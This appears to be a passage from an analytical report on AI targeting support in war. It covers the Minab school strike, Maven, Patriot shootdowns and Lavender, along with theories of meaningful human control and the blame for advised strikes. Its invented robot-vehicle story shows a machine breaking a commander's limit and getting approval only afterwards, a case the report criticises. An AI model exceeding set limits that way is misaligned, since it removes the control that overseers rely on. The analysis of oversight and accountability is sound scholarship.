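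An operator who believes that software checks the age of every entry will assume that an entry without a warning is current, even if the software never checked it. The lack of a signal from the Tornado's transponder misled the Patriot crew in a similar way, although it suggested danger, whereas the lack of a warning in Minab suggested safety. According to Müller and colleagues, integrators' duties include telling users what a system can't do. At Central Command, either nobody did this or some of the staff didn't take it in.

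After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. One person familiar with the work said these had already caught some anomalies. So some form of the check that the staff imagined was feasible within months.

#### Warnings that commanders passed over

A different account places the failure with senior commanders, who, according to CNN's sources, approved strikes despite database warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, writes that two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets and said it contributed directly to the strike on the school. The alerts were part of the platform staff use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence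 warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* names the databases as MIDB, an old one, and MARS, the AI-based system meant to replace it.

Some staff may have waited for a warning from Maven while their commanders overrode warnings in another system, but these two problems would need different remedies. Displaying the alert in Maven could help if the people handling the target never saw it. If commanders saw it and went ahead, they would probably have overridden another alert too.

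The number of entries that carried the warning is not public. If most of the entries for Iran did, commanders could not have used it to tell the school from a missile depot, and the only useful response was to check all of those entries. If each check took an analyst 20 minutes, 1,000 entries would take 333 hours, or a little over two eight-hour shifts for 20 analysts. This estimate leaves out the time needed to get new images, and staff had many more than 1,000 candidates, but it suggests that the checks would have delayed the attack by days rather than months.

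Hegseth's cuts had also removed about 90% of the staff in several civilian-harm teams. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, though it later got a handful back, according to Straight Arrow News. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews, which include mapping the civilians around a target, weren't mandatory but had become routine in recent years. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that commanders had also chosen not to involve the team in planning, so the staff cuts weren't the only reason there was no review. A review might not have caught the mistake, since several analysts had already looked at the building without correcting the entry.

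#### Was it the AI?

In the first weeks, much of the reporting said the software was not at fault. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who said that the compound was probably on a list the United States had built up over decades, and that analysts had missed the changes or failed to enter them. *The New York Times*, quoted by the Arms Control Association, reported that officials thought the cause was probably "human error in wartime" and not new technology. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because software can compare old and new images pixel by pixel. He also reported that people would normally have reviewed each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and could have asked for such a comparison if something seemed odd, but it isn't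 known whether anyone did.

This kind of error is older than Maven. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA picked the wrong building and checked it against databases that still listed the embassy at its old address. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that an intelligence officer had raised doubts about the building before the strike.

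The early reporting was right about where the false information came from, but that doesn't mean the AI made no difference. A stale database entry becomes dangerous when someone selects it and nobody checks it. By the investigators' account, Maven helped select this one, let a limited staff prepare so many targets that careful review of each became difficult, and gave some of them false confidence that a check had taken place. Former officials in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) similarly say that the systems largely did what they were programmed to do, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

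Commanders could have used the same software and still allowed time for review. They chose to hit 1,000 targets on the first day and to leave out the civilian-harm team. It seems that old human errors put the school in the database, and that haste and misplaced confidence in software kept it on the target list.

#### How firm the account is

Several newsrooms have independently reported that the intelligence was out of date. The analyst's remark is nearly as well supported, since a US official confirmed to the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the school about seven years earlier. The claim that staff relied too much on AI is less well supported. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* repeats it, but attributes it to the same Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times appears to have carried, so the two articles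 count as one source.

The unnamed officials also had their own interests. An officer can protect colleagues by blaming software, and someone who objected to the staff cuts has a reason to stress them. Descriptions of the target differ. One of the Post's sources said the military had identified the building as a factory, another mentioned an arms depot in the same area, and later accounts call it a naval facility. Nobody has publicly named the person who approved the strike.

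The investigator submitted a report to Central Command in April. According to Cohen, the command restricted access to the interviews with those involved, and by early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy strike. A US official told CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the delay came from having to examine failures going back years. In October, sources told Bloomberg that the Pentagon wanted to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections. Officials had still not explained the cause in late November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by The Atlantic.

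### Common causes and missing rates

A human check mostly repeats the machine's error when the person approving the attack has little other information or doesn't have to consult it. In most of these cases, that person had little information that the machine lacked. The Patriot crew saw the track that the system had already misclassified, and the commander in Minab apparently had a target file based on the same stale entry that Maven had ranked. If Abraham's sources are right, Israeli officers had access to more information but didn't have to consult it.

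Senior people had also settled much of the outcome before the operator acted. They chose how crews would train, how long a review should take, how many civilians a strike was allowed to kill and how many targets to hit on the first day. Retraining the operator would not have changed those decisions. But the time available differed greatly between cases. A crew that thinks a missile is one minute away needs better classification rules and practice with false alarms. The United States had about ten years to notice a wall around a school, and needed to link two databases.

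This evidence doesn't show how often such systems fail. Even for Patriot, where the number of mistaken shootdowns is known, the rate depends on what they are compared with. Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war, nine against real ballistic missiles and two that were these shootdowns. Friendly aircraft were therefore hit in 18% of engagements, which is the relevant rate for a crew deciding whether to believe an alarm. For a pilot deciding whether to fly, the relevant rate is per sortie. The Defense Science Board pointed out that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, which makes one shootdown for every 20,500.

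For the other cases, even the number of mistakes is unknown. People noticed when a Tornado failed to return, and a destroyed school is hard to hide. But if Lavender marked a civil defence worker as a militant and a strike killed him at home, the army may have recorded his death as a success. Such failures would make the true error rate higher than it appears from the famous cases. Those cases also leave out successes, such as a strike that somebody cancelled because Maven had drawn attention to a family in the yard. American and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets by the end of the first month in Iran, according to O'Connor. Knowing that one of them was a school doesn't establish an error rate of 1 in 13,000, because nobody outside the military has audited the other strikes.

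Deaths could also rise while the error rate falls, if the software lets a force make more strikes. A force that makes 100 strikes a day and hits the wrong target in 2% of them makes two mistakes a day. If software halves the error rate but lets the force make 1,000 strikes a day, it makes ten. Albergotti, who expects automation to prove safer on average, concedes that it could still produce deadly errors at scale. To find out how the software affects errors, a military would have to investigate a random sample of its strikes, including those it believes went well, and record what the software recommended and what the operator did to check it each time.

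## When is human control meaningful?

If Abraham's sources are right, an officer approved each strike on a junior suspect in Gaza after about 20 seconds. Each strike would therefore pass a test that requires only human approval. People began to demand meaningful human control because that test is so easy to pass.

### From autonomous weapons to decision support

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, when governments were starting to discuss autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) restates the group's principle that people, not algorithms, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and therefore morally responsible for them.

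The term "meaningful human control" caught on partly because "control" implies more than being in the loop, and "meaningful" implies that the quality of that control matters. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but decides very little. Governments never agreed on the term, though. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the United Nations' expert group on autonomous weapons has moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*.

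People who accepted the phrase "meaningful human control" disagreed about when the control has to happen. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe one view, that NATO's existing targeting procedures are enough because commanders exercise control when they plan an attack and choose the weapon. The opposing view is that an operator must decide to start each attack shortly before it happens. Van Diggelen's slides, *Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control* (2019), present this second view as a demand for control over individual attacks and not only over whole operations. The slides also include two rival positions, that battles are too fast for people and that machines with artificial ethics could make war more humane.

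In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) extend this argument to decision support, even though a person makes every decision by design. Article 36 originally worried about perfunctory control, which an operator can also exercise over a decision support system.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted a definition of meaningful human control that engineers and officials could use, and they took it from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may know that he ought to go out and help a person in the street, but the fear keeps him indoors. His behaviour comes from his own mind, yet it doesn't respond to the reason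 he recognises.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same idea to a process that includes people, software and weapons. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The first is *tracking*. The whole process must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Suppose a commander refuses to strike a building if there are children inside. The system that informs the commander has to meet two requirements:

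1. If there were no children in the building, the system would not report any.
2. If there were children in the building, the system would report them.

The report must then prevent the strike when children are present. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that no system meets these requirements perfectly, so someone has to decide how reliable a system must be.

The word "would" is important, because a system can get the right answers for the wrong reason. For example, one image classifier was trained to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on its pictures because most of the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A test on similar pictures would not have revealed the problem.

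The second condition is *tracing*. The interview study *Many roads lead to Rome* quotes their formula, which requires that a system's actions be traceable to "a proper moral understanding" in at least one person who designs or uses it. The idea comes from cases such as that of a driver who is too drunk to make decisions when he crashes. He is still responsible, because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. With complex technology, the earlier choice may be someone else's. A pilot relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and an accident may trace back to them if they failed to do their jobs.

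Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that operators also have a duty to check whether a system will allow them to do what they ought to do. For example, a targeteer who will have to verify buildings should find out before the operation whether the software shows how old its evidence is.

Neither condition requires the relevant reasons to be the operator's. They could be a designer's, a commander's or a legislature's. A system under meaningful human control can also serve bad ends, since it may respond perfectly to the wishes of someone who wants the wrong thing.

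### Four properties for engineers

Tracking and tracing are still rather abstract for someone designing a screen. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, therefore proposed four properties that a system of people and AI should have. Their examples are automated cars and software that assesses job applicants, and this report adds the applications to targeting.

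1. *An explicit moral domain.* Designers specify the situations in which the system can work and those in which it ought to work, and they keep it within both. A detector might be able to find vehicles in a crowded market although the force has decided never to use it there.
2. *Compatible representations.* The people and the software have matching pictures of the task, of each other's limits and of who is in charge. At Central Command, some staff thought that Maven would warn them about stale intelligence, so their picture of the system was wrong.
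3. *Ability and authority that match responsibility.* Nobody should be responsible for more than they have the authority to control, or have authority over more than they are able to control.
4. *Explicit links between the system's actions and human decisions.* People who make a morally important decision know at the time that they are responsible for it, and an investigator can later find the decisions that led to any outcome.

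The third property can be written as a simple rule:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Ability includes time, skill and information. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a manager who has the final say over hiring but just signs off on the software's recommendations. Giving a targeting officer the authority to refuse any strike, but no way to discover a reason to refuse, would break the rule in the same way.

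Engineers, philosophers and designers developed the four properties by brainstorming, and their paper doesn't test whether the properties improve anyone's decisions. The group acknowledges that moral limits are harder to enforce than physical ones. Software can keep a drone out of a marked area, but people disagree about where the moral boundaries lie, so the group wants humans to decide when a system may depart from them.

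### Three test cases

In one hypothetical attack, an officer takes 20 seconds to approve a strike on a man whom software has marked as a fighter. In a second, an officer has a day to decide whether to strike a building, but all the evidence comes from the same faulty source that the software used. In a third, a commander sets tight limits for a well-tested autonomous weapon but does not approve individual shots.

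| Case | Did a person approve this strike? | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | Yes | Fails for any fact that the officer has no time to check and the software gets wrong | Probably leads past the officer to whoever set the pace |
| A day, but a faulty source | Yes | Fails, because the file would look the same if the building were a school | Passes on a literal reading if anyone involved knew the source's weakness |
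| Tight limits, no individual approval | No | Can pass while conditions stay within the limits | Passes if the commander understands the tests and the limits |

In the first case, suppose the officer checks only that the target is male, as one of Abraham's sources said he did. The officer would approve the strike even if the man were a civil defence worker carrying a fighter's old phone, because he doesn't check whether the target is a fighter. The short time is a problem here because that check takes longer than 20 seconds, though 20 seconds might be plenty to recognise a tank in an empty desert.

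A commander could reply that the software itself responds to that fact, since about 90% of the names in a sample were reportedly right. Whether this is enough depends on which reasons are relevant. If the reason is to hit as many suspected fighters as possible, the process tracks it well. But a check that misses nearly every wrongly marked man does little to spare people who aren't fighters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that their definition can't settle such a dispute, because people first have to agree on the norms the system should follow.

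The answer is different again under tracing. The officer who gives the approval may know little about how the software produced its score. But if the reports are right, whoever higher up let officers rely on the list had seen that sample's result, and so knew roughly how often the list was wrong and what would happen to the people on it.

In the second case, the officer reads the file twice, consults a legal adviser and asks sensible questions. Every answer relies on the same database entry, which lists the building as a depot and hasn't been updated for years. Judged by effort, this decision is better than the first officer's. Yet if the building had become a school, the file would be the same, so the officer would still approve the strike.

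The decision would fail tracking even if the building were still a depot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of a viewer who sees Roger Federer reach match point on television, switches off and concludes that he has won Wimbledon. Federer has won, but the viewer was watching the previous year's final, which the broadcaster was showing because rain had interrupted the match. The viewer is right by luck and would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Similarly, an officer with an outdated file may hit a lawful target without having controlled whether the target was lawful.

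This case also shows a weakness in tracing, which requires understanding in at least one person. An engineer may know that the software never checks dates, and a data steward may know that the entry is old, but neither is present when the officer decides. In Minab, an analyst had recognised years earlier that the building had changed, but this made no difference. The person who understands needs to be able to affect the decision, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' rule about ability and authority comes close to requiring this.

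In the third case, a ship's commander expects a missile attack. For two hours, the commander allows a defensive weapon to fire at fast, low objects heading straight for the ship in an area with no civilian traffic. Tests have shown that the weapon doesn't fire at airliners or slower aircraft, and the crew can switch it off. The weapon therefore responds to the commander's reasons although nobody approves each shot, and the commander understands what it will do.

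This result holds only within the limits. The weapon might fire at a friendly jet returning low and fast, and the commander would need to have anticipated that. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show what can happen when such rules are too broad. Amoroso and colleagues quote a similar requirement from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which wants limits on the duration, area and scale of an autonomous weapon's use, with people able to intervene.

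Those who insist on a human decision for each attack would still reject the third case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account doesn't refute them, because it offers necessary conditions and allows for additional ones. But it does show that approving each attack individually doesn't by itself make the process more responsive to the facts, so they need another reason to require it, such as the view that a machine should never decide whether a person dies.

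### Control that practice has already worn away

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts examined what armed forces had come to accept in practice, by studying air defence systems, which have had automated functions for decades, and shootdowns such as those of Iran Air 655 and the aircraft that Patriot missiles hit in 2003. They argued that operators had gradually moved from making decisions to supervising a machine's decisions. Operators need to understand how the system works, know what is happening around them and be able to question the system's output. Bode and Watts concluded that crews often lacked the means to do this.

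They were also concerned with precedent. Each new system left the operator slightly less to do, and armed forces treated each arrangement as normal. When diplomats later asked how much human control was appropriate, existing practice already suggested a low level. On this account, a rule that only required states to keep their current level of control would protect very little.

Shootdowns are cases in which control failed, so they can't show how often crews corrected a machine. Air defence is also unusual because a missile may arrive in a minute. But the argument about precedent doesn't depend on the failure rate, and it could apply to decision support. If one army reviews targets in two minutes, the next can call three minutes cautious. Both later took part in a project, listed by the Center for War Studies (2026), that looked for practices to sustain and strengthen human control, so neither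 seems to regard the decline as inevitable.

### Extending the requirement to advice

Amoroso and colleagues separate two kinds of time pressure. In some situations time is inherently scarce. A nuclear missile, for example, usually arrives in less than 30 minutes. In others, the military creates the scarcity itself. They cite reports that software took the Israeli army from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged officers by how many targets they produced. That would be a 730-fold increase, so the time for each target had to fall unless the number of reviewers grew at the same rate. These reports rest largely on the same journalist's unnamed sources, but any headquarters that rewards officers for approving targets and not for checking them would create this pressure.

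Faster software doesn't necessarily help even when time is inherently scarce. Advocates hope that AI will detect a nuclear launch sooner and so give leaders longer to think. Amoroso and colleagues reply that leaders would have to verify the alarm, because even a very accurate system could produce a rare and catastrophic false one. People also have to check alarms from older sensors, so only the extra checking time counts against the AI. If the software detected a launch five minutes sooner but its alarms took eight minutes longer to verify than the old ones, leaders would have three minutes less to think. If engineers made the new alarms easy to compare with radar, leaders could gain time instead.

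Amoroso and colleagues adapt the ICRC's requirement for autonomous weapons to decision support systems. They say that human decision-makers must be able to assess whether the system's account of the situation is true, form a considered judgement about its recommendations, evaluate the likely real-world effects of acting on them, and filter its information and advice. Neither officer meets this requirement, because the one with 20 seconds has no time for most of these tasks, and the one with the stale file has time for all of them but can't assess whether the system's account is true.

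It may miss a third kind of officer, who could check the intelligence but doesn't have to, as Abraham's sources described. Such an officer is arguably "in a position" to assess the output. Amoroso and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They point out that someone who overrides the machine and is wrong will personally take the blame, while someone who follows it can blame the machine. An officer's incentives therefore matter as much as their access to evidence.

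They propose three remedies. Designers should slow the process down where the stakes are high and flag situations where people are likely to rely too much on the machine. Armed forces should state who is responsible for what, from design to use. Training should produce "reflective skepticism" and not just familiarity with the controls. None of these is a tested remedy, and the third needs care because the experiments on automation suggest that practice with a system's real failures works better than general warnings.

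### NATO's map of methods

Slower screens, clearer roles and better training affect one another, and a research group at NATO's Science and Technology Organization tried to describe how in *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*. The report is dated December 2025, and GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026) gives its release date as 14 January 2026. The group treats control as something that emerges from people, technology and organisations together and needs attention throughout a system's life, so an engineer can't install it as a single feature.

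The NATO report distinguishes control along three dimensions:

- *When:* in real time or in advance.
- *By whom:* by one person or by several.
- *What:* directly or indirectly.

These dimensions help describe the test cases. The officer with 20 seconds nominally has real-time control, but the people who set the pace exercised most of the control in advance. The ship's commander has prior control and can also stop the weapon in real time. In the case of the officer with the stale file, control is distributed among people who don't know what the others know.

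Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) developed the model in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* to connect a single person and machine with the organisation around them, then with society and the wider environment. They place 17 methods in the model, including design guidelines, measures of situation awareness and training for organisations. Their favourite comparison is horse riding. A rider controls a horse through reins and a bit, but also through training, trust and knowledge of how horses behave, and can let the horse choose its own footing without giving up control of the journey.

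The Minab strike shows why the levels matter. An on-screen warning would have been a method at the level of the person and the machine. The headquarters decided how much time to allow for review, and the Pentagon's leadership cut civilian-harm staff. A better warning might have achieved little if nobody had the time or the colleagues to act on it, and extra staff might not have helped much if the file gave them no sign of a problem.

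A map of this kind helps designers look for gaps, but it can't show how much control is enough. Nordic Defence Sector reports that the group sees no universal solution and hopes its methods will be a basis for further research into practical solutions.

### Is the term too vague?

After more than a decade, people still use the phrase "meaningful human control" in different ways. The review *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health* found no consistent picture of which conditions are essential, although 17 of its records mentioned tracing and 12 mentioned tracking. Woodcock (2023), in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*, summarises three more specific criticisms that the international law researcher Klaudia Klonowska made at a 2023 expert panel on military decision support. She said that "control" assumes that people stand above the machine and can govern what it does.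 In her view, the word also treats human judgement as separate from the machine's influence, although the two are inseparable. Her third criticism was that it suggests a yes-or-no answer, although an operator with five hours interacts with a system very differently from one with a single hour.

There is more agreement than this suggests. Hepworth and colleagues, who want to replace the term, cite two studies that found four elements common to most definitions. Operators need training and clear information. They need a way to intervene and enough time to use it. The system must be predictable, reliable and well tested. People must be accountable for it from design to retirement. Someone who accepts just the first two elements can reject the 20-second approval of a suspect without knowing exactly how much time would be enough. Many useful legal terms, such as "reasonable", also lack exact boundaries.

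Tracking also answers part of Klonowska's second complaint. Evaluators treat the person and the machine as one process and check whether its outcome would change if the facts did, so they don't have to work out which part of the judgement was human. They can also measure degrees of tracking. In the earlier example of planted errors, the careful reviewer accepted about 2 of 20 flags on civilian objects, while the habitual one accepted about 18. Someone still has to decide what counts as a pass, because no definition can settle that.

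At the same panel, Neil Davison, who works on weapons at the ICRC, defended the focus on human control because it connects the technology to legal duties and ethical responsibilities. He warned that a person could otherwise become a spectator or a "rubber stamp". An army could call its human-machine interaction excellent because operators found the screen pleasant to use, but it would have a harder time claiming that they were in control if they could never have refused a strike.

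### Does control belong with the commander?

Hepworth and colleagues argue that control is the wrong model for armed forces, because commanders don't direct every movement of their subordinates. Many Western forces practise mission command, in which the commander explains the purpose and limits of an operation and subordinates decide how to carry it out. A machine that waits for a person to confirm each step loses much of its speed, and it may stop working when the enemy jams its communications. Hepworth and colleagues instead propose "meaningful human command", in which a machine acts on its own within the commander's stated intent.

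They illustrate this with an invented story about a robot vehicle that has to take a wounded soldier to surgery. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if it expects a detour to add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the best detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves the decision while the detour is under way.

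On a one-hour journey, the vehicle would exceed the limit by 72 seconds, and a good human driver would surely have done the same. The danger is that the vehicle broke the commander's limit to serve the commander's purpose, and the approval came only afterwards. If the task were a strike and the limit concerned civilians, approval after the fact would be worthless. The commander could make some limits absolute but, as with any control in advance, would have to foresee which ones. Hepworth and colleagues themselves say that the mutual trust on which mission command depends doesn't apply to machines.

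Hepworth and colleagues disagree with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven less than it seems, because they define meaningful human control more narrowly, as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. A ship's commander who sets limits in advance can satisfy both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions, tracking and tracing, and this is roughly what Hepworth and colleagues mean by command. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) also allows for both direct oversight and control exercised in advance. It defines meaningful involvement as a sustained ability to understand and challenge a system's output, either at the point of decision or through authority over the system's design. It still calls for mandatory human checkpoints where a decision could lead to escalation.

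Moving control up to the commander solves less when AI is used for decision support. A commander can order that nobody strike a school, and every officer may fully share that intent, but they will still strike one if it is listed as a depot. Someone has to examine the particular building, and that person needs evidence and time as well as a clear statement of purpose.

### Can insisting on a person make things worse?

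Human control can be meaningful even when people normally defer to a machine, and aircraft collision-avoidance systems are the best example. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain that when two aircraft are about to collide, the policy is for pilots to defer to the system because it coordinates with the other aircraft faster than people can. Pilots may override it only in special circumstances, such as when the other pilot has obviously overridden theirs. The meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues also support deferring to the AI on tasks at which it is better than the person.

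This is a serious objection to any rule that requires a person to decide at the last moment in every case. It is much weaker against tracking and tracing, which allow people to decide in advance that a machine should act. A pilot who follows the collision warning is carrying out a policy that people chose after studying how the system behaves. The pilot's reasons also match the system's purpose, which is to avoid a crash.

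Most targeting decisions lack the features that make this policy work. Everyone agrees that two aircraft should not collide, and the system measures what matters, the distance between them. A targeting system measures pixels, phone signals and database entries, from which someone must infer whether a building is a school. A force can't say that removing the person would save lives until it has investigated enough strikes to know how often its software is wrong about civilians.

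Keeping a person in the decision doesn't save lives by itself. An officer who only delays the machine's choice by 20 seconds gives the enemy time to move and civilians almost no protection. A force that wants a person to make the decision has to give them evidence from outside the system and enough time to use it. If it can't, it would be more honest to judge the system as a weapon that selects its own targets, and to limit and test it accordingly.

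## Who is to blame when an advised decision goes wrong?

Suppose nobody in the bakery example checks the age of the database entry. An analyst and an officer accept the supposed army workshop as a target, and the strike kills nine people. The victims' families ask who is responsible. Several answers could be true, because "responsible" has several meanings.

### Four senses of responsibility

*Bad, mad, and cooked* (Devitt, 2022), a chapter on civilian deaths caused by human-AI military teams, uses a list of five kinds of responsibility: causal, moral, legal, role and virtue (how trustworthy a person or organisation is). For the bakery, four senses matter most, because moral responsibility covers both deserving blame and owing an explanation.

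- *Causing the harm.* The crew, the officer, the analyst and the person who left the entry unchanged all helped to cause the deaths. So did the software, much as a faulty brake helps to cause a crash.
- *Holding a duty.* Someone's job included checking that the building was still a workshop, whether or not they did it.
- *Deserving blame.* Someone acted wrongly, with enough knowledge and control for others to hold it against them.
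- *Owing an account.* Someone must explain what happened and why. A head teacher owes parents this after an accident on a school trip, even if nobody could have prevented it.

AI advice adds another cause of the outcome and makes the operator's contribution hard to establish. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) finds this especially clear with decision support, because the software takes over much of the work that leads to a decision. Duties stay the same unless someone rewrites them, so an analyst may still have to verify a target when there is no longer time to do it. Someone must still account for the decision, but this becomes harder. For example, an officer can report that the software ranked a building highly without being able to explain why. The effect on blame is the most disputed of these changes, because blame depends on what people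 knew and could control.

### The argument that nobody is to blame

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that the makers and operators of a machine that learns can't predict what it will do, so it is unfair to hold them responsible for its actions. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) illustrates the principle behind this, which is much older than computers, with a driver whose car loses a wheel. If she had the car checked regularly and drove carefully, she isn't to blame for the crash.

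Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war by imagining an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs surrendering soldiers. In his view, neither the programmers nor the commander controlled that choice, and nobody can punish a machine, because it can't suffer. He concluded that such weapons would be unethical, because people who kill in war owe their enemies, at a minimum, someone who can answer for each death, and grieving relatives are entitled to know who that is.

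Sparrow also saw that a version of the problem arises when a person has the last word. His example is a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark other aircraft as friend or foe. If a mark is wrong and the pilot fires, is the pilot responsible? Adapted to a targeting officer, the argument goes like this:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and knew, or should have known, that they risked causing it.
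2. The officer could not tell that this recommendation was wrong.
3. The designers and commanders did not make this decision.
4. Software can't deserve blame.
5. So nobody deserves blame for the deaths.

This conclusion is only about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish the "culpability gap" from three others. As Kneer and Christen summarise them, people may be unable to explain what a complex system did, citizens may be unable to get an explanation from public bodies, and those who design or use AI may lack the awareness, ability or motivation to do their duty.

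It also matters whether no one is responsible or the responsible person is just hard to find. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which discusses AI advice to commanders, describes the responsibility gap as agency spread out in ways that "obscure responsibility". A good investigator might still find a person obscured in this way, but in a true gap even a perfect investigation would find no one responsible.

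*The Start Button Problem* (2025) tries to close the gap by pointing out that nothing would have happened if a person hadn't started the system. The argument seems even stronger for advice, because the officer approves the strike after seeing the software's output. But it shows only that the officer helped to cause the deaths and could have refused. A nurse who injects a drug from a mislabelled bottle also makes the final decision, and few people would blame her if she had no reason to doubt the label.

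### Should the officer have known?

According to Devitt, people deserve blame only if they understood the situation, were able to intervene and decided freely. She adds that people who were misinformed by others don't deserve blame unless their own actions kept them from being properly informed. Philosophers call this exception culpable ignorance.

The claim that the officer could not tell is therefore ambiguous. Perhaps nothing on the screen distinguished this recommendation from the others. But she may have known that old entries cause mistakes, that the date was one click away and that she hadn't checked it. In that case she didn't know about the bakery because she skipped a check, and she can deserve blame for that.

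How much an officer is to blame depends on what she was thinking when she accepted the advice. Devitt calls people reckless if they foresee a harm and do nothing to prevent it, and negligent if they never consider a probable harm. An officer who thinks the advice could be out of date and accepts it anyway is reckless. If that possibility has never occurred to her, she is at most negligent, and less so if her instructors never mentioned it.

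Ignorance is a better excuse when checking would not have revealed the problem. Suppose the screen displays yesterday's date only because somebody corrected the spelling of the street name. Looking at the date would have made the officer more confident in the entry, so her failure to look was careless but made no difference to whether the bakers died. Whether she deserves blame for the deaths or only for her carelessness is an old dispute about moral luck, and the software doesn't make it easier to settle.

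### Blame for choosing the pace

Commanders decide how the people under them make decisions. Suppose a headquarters reviews 1,000 strike recommendations a day, and 20 of them are wrong. A two-minute review catches 5 of the 20, and a ten-minute review catches 15. Choosing the shorter review means 15 wrong strikes a day instead of 5. The longer review would take another 133 hours of work a day, or nearly 17 eight-hour shifts. If the commander can't find 17 more reviewers, the existing ones could review 200 recommendations for ten minutes each in the same time. About four of those would be wrong, and one would get through.

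A commander who chooses two minutes can know that there will be about 15, even if he can't know that the bakery will be one of them. That knowledge is enough to blame him if the choice was unreasonable.

Sparrow accepts similar reasoning for artillery. A commander who orders long-range fire takes the risk that some shells will miss and remains responsible for them. Sparrow rejects the comparison for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the commander would answer for choices he didn't control. Software that mistakes a bakery for a workshop at a roughly known rate is much more like artillery. Sparrow also notes that if the makers have disclosed a limitation, responsibility passes to those who use the system anyway.

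However, the commander is to blame for the earlier choice only if it was wrong given what he knew when he made it. All intelligence contains errors, and a commander might be right to accept more of them to stop rockets killing hundreds of people a day. He also has an excuse if testers had promised that a two-minute review would catch 15 of the 20 errors, and the investigation should then move on to the testers.

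Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that the holder of a certain office agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does, in exchange for the prestige of the post. This is a good way to decide who must account for what happened, because families and superiors would know whom to ask. It is a less convincing way to assign blame. Signing gives the officer no extra knowledge or control, so Sparrow's worry about punishing people for what they couldn't control remains. An ambitious officer might also sign without understanding the software.

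### Many people, each partly to blame

Several people can share the blame for a decision even if none of them deserves all of it. Schulzke answers Sparrow in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* by locating responsibility within the military chain of command. An analyst may deserve a little blame for rushing, and the commander who made him rush may deserve much more. These shares needn't add up to a fixed total. If two people could each have stopped a strike with one phone call and neither did, the second person's failure doesn't obviously halve the first person's blame.

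Blame is harder to assign when everyone behaves reasonably and the strike still hits the wrong building. If each person in the bakery case had good reason to assume that someone else had checked the entry's age, the fault lies in how the steps fit together. Coordinating those steps may also have been someone's job. If it was no one's job, Devitt would hold the organisation itself responsible.

Devitt follows the political scientist Neta Crawford, who argues that armed forces tend to attribute civilian deaths to a few bad soldiers who meant to kill or mad ones who lost control, and overlook deaths that result regularly from their own rules, procedures and training. Devitt adds good soldiers whom the force has "cooked" by putting them in situations where they can't make good decisions. Critics reply that an organisation can't feel guilt. This is a reason to doubt that it deserves blame in the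 way a person does, but it can still owe an explanation, pay compensation and change its procedures.

The responsibility-gap argument therefore fails for many advised decisions, because it covers only the final error and leaves out the earlier faults that made such errors likely. It succeeds in cases where the software was well tested, the evidence was recent, the review was adequate and the system failed in a way nobody had reason to expect, because then nobody is to blame. Sparrow accepts that such accidents happen in every war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible.

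Language models may produce more of these cases, because even their developers struggle to list the ways they fail. But a commander who knows this and still acts on a model's output without independent evidence can deserve blame, because he is taking a risk he knows he can't estimate.

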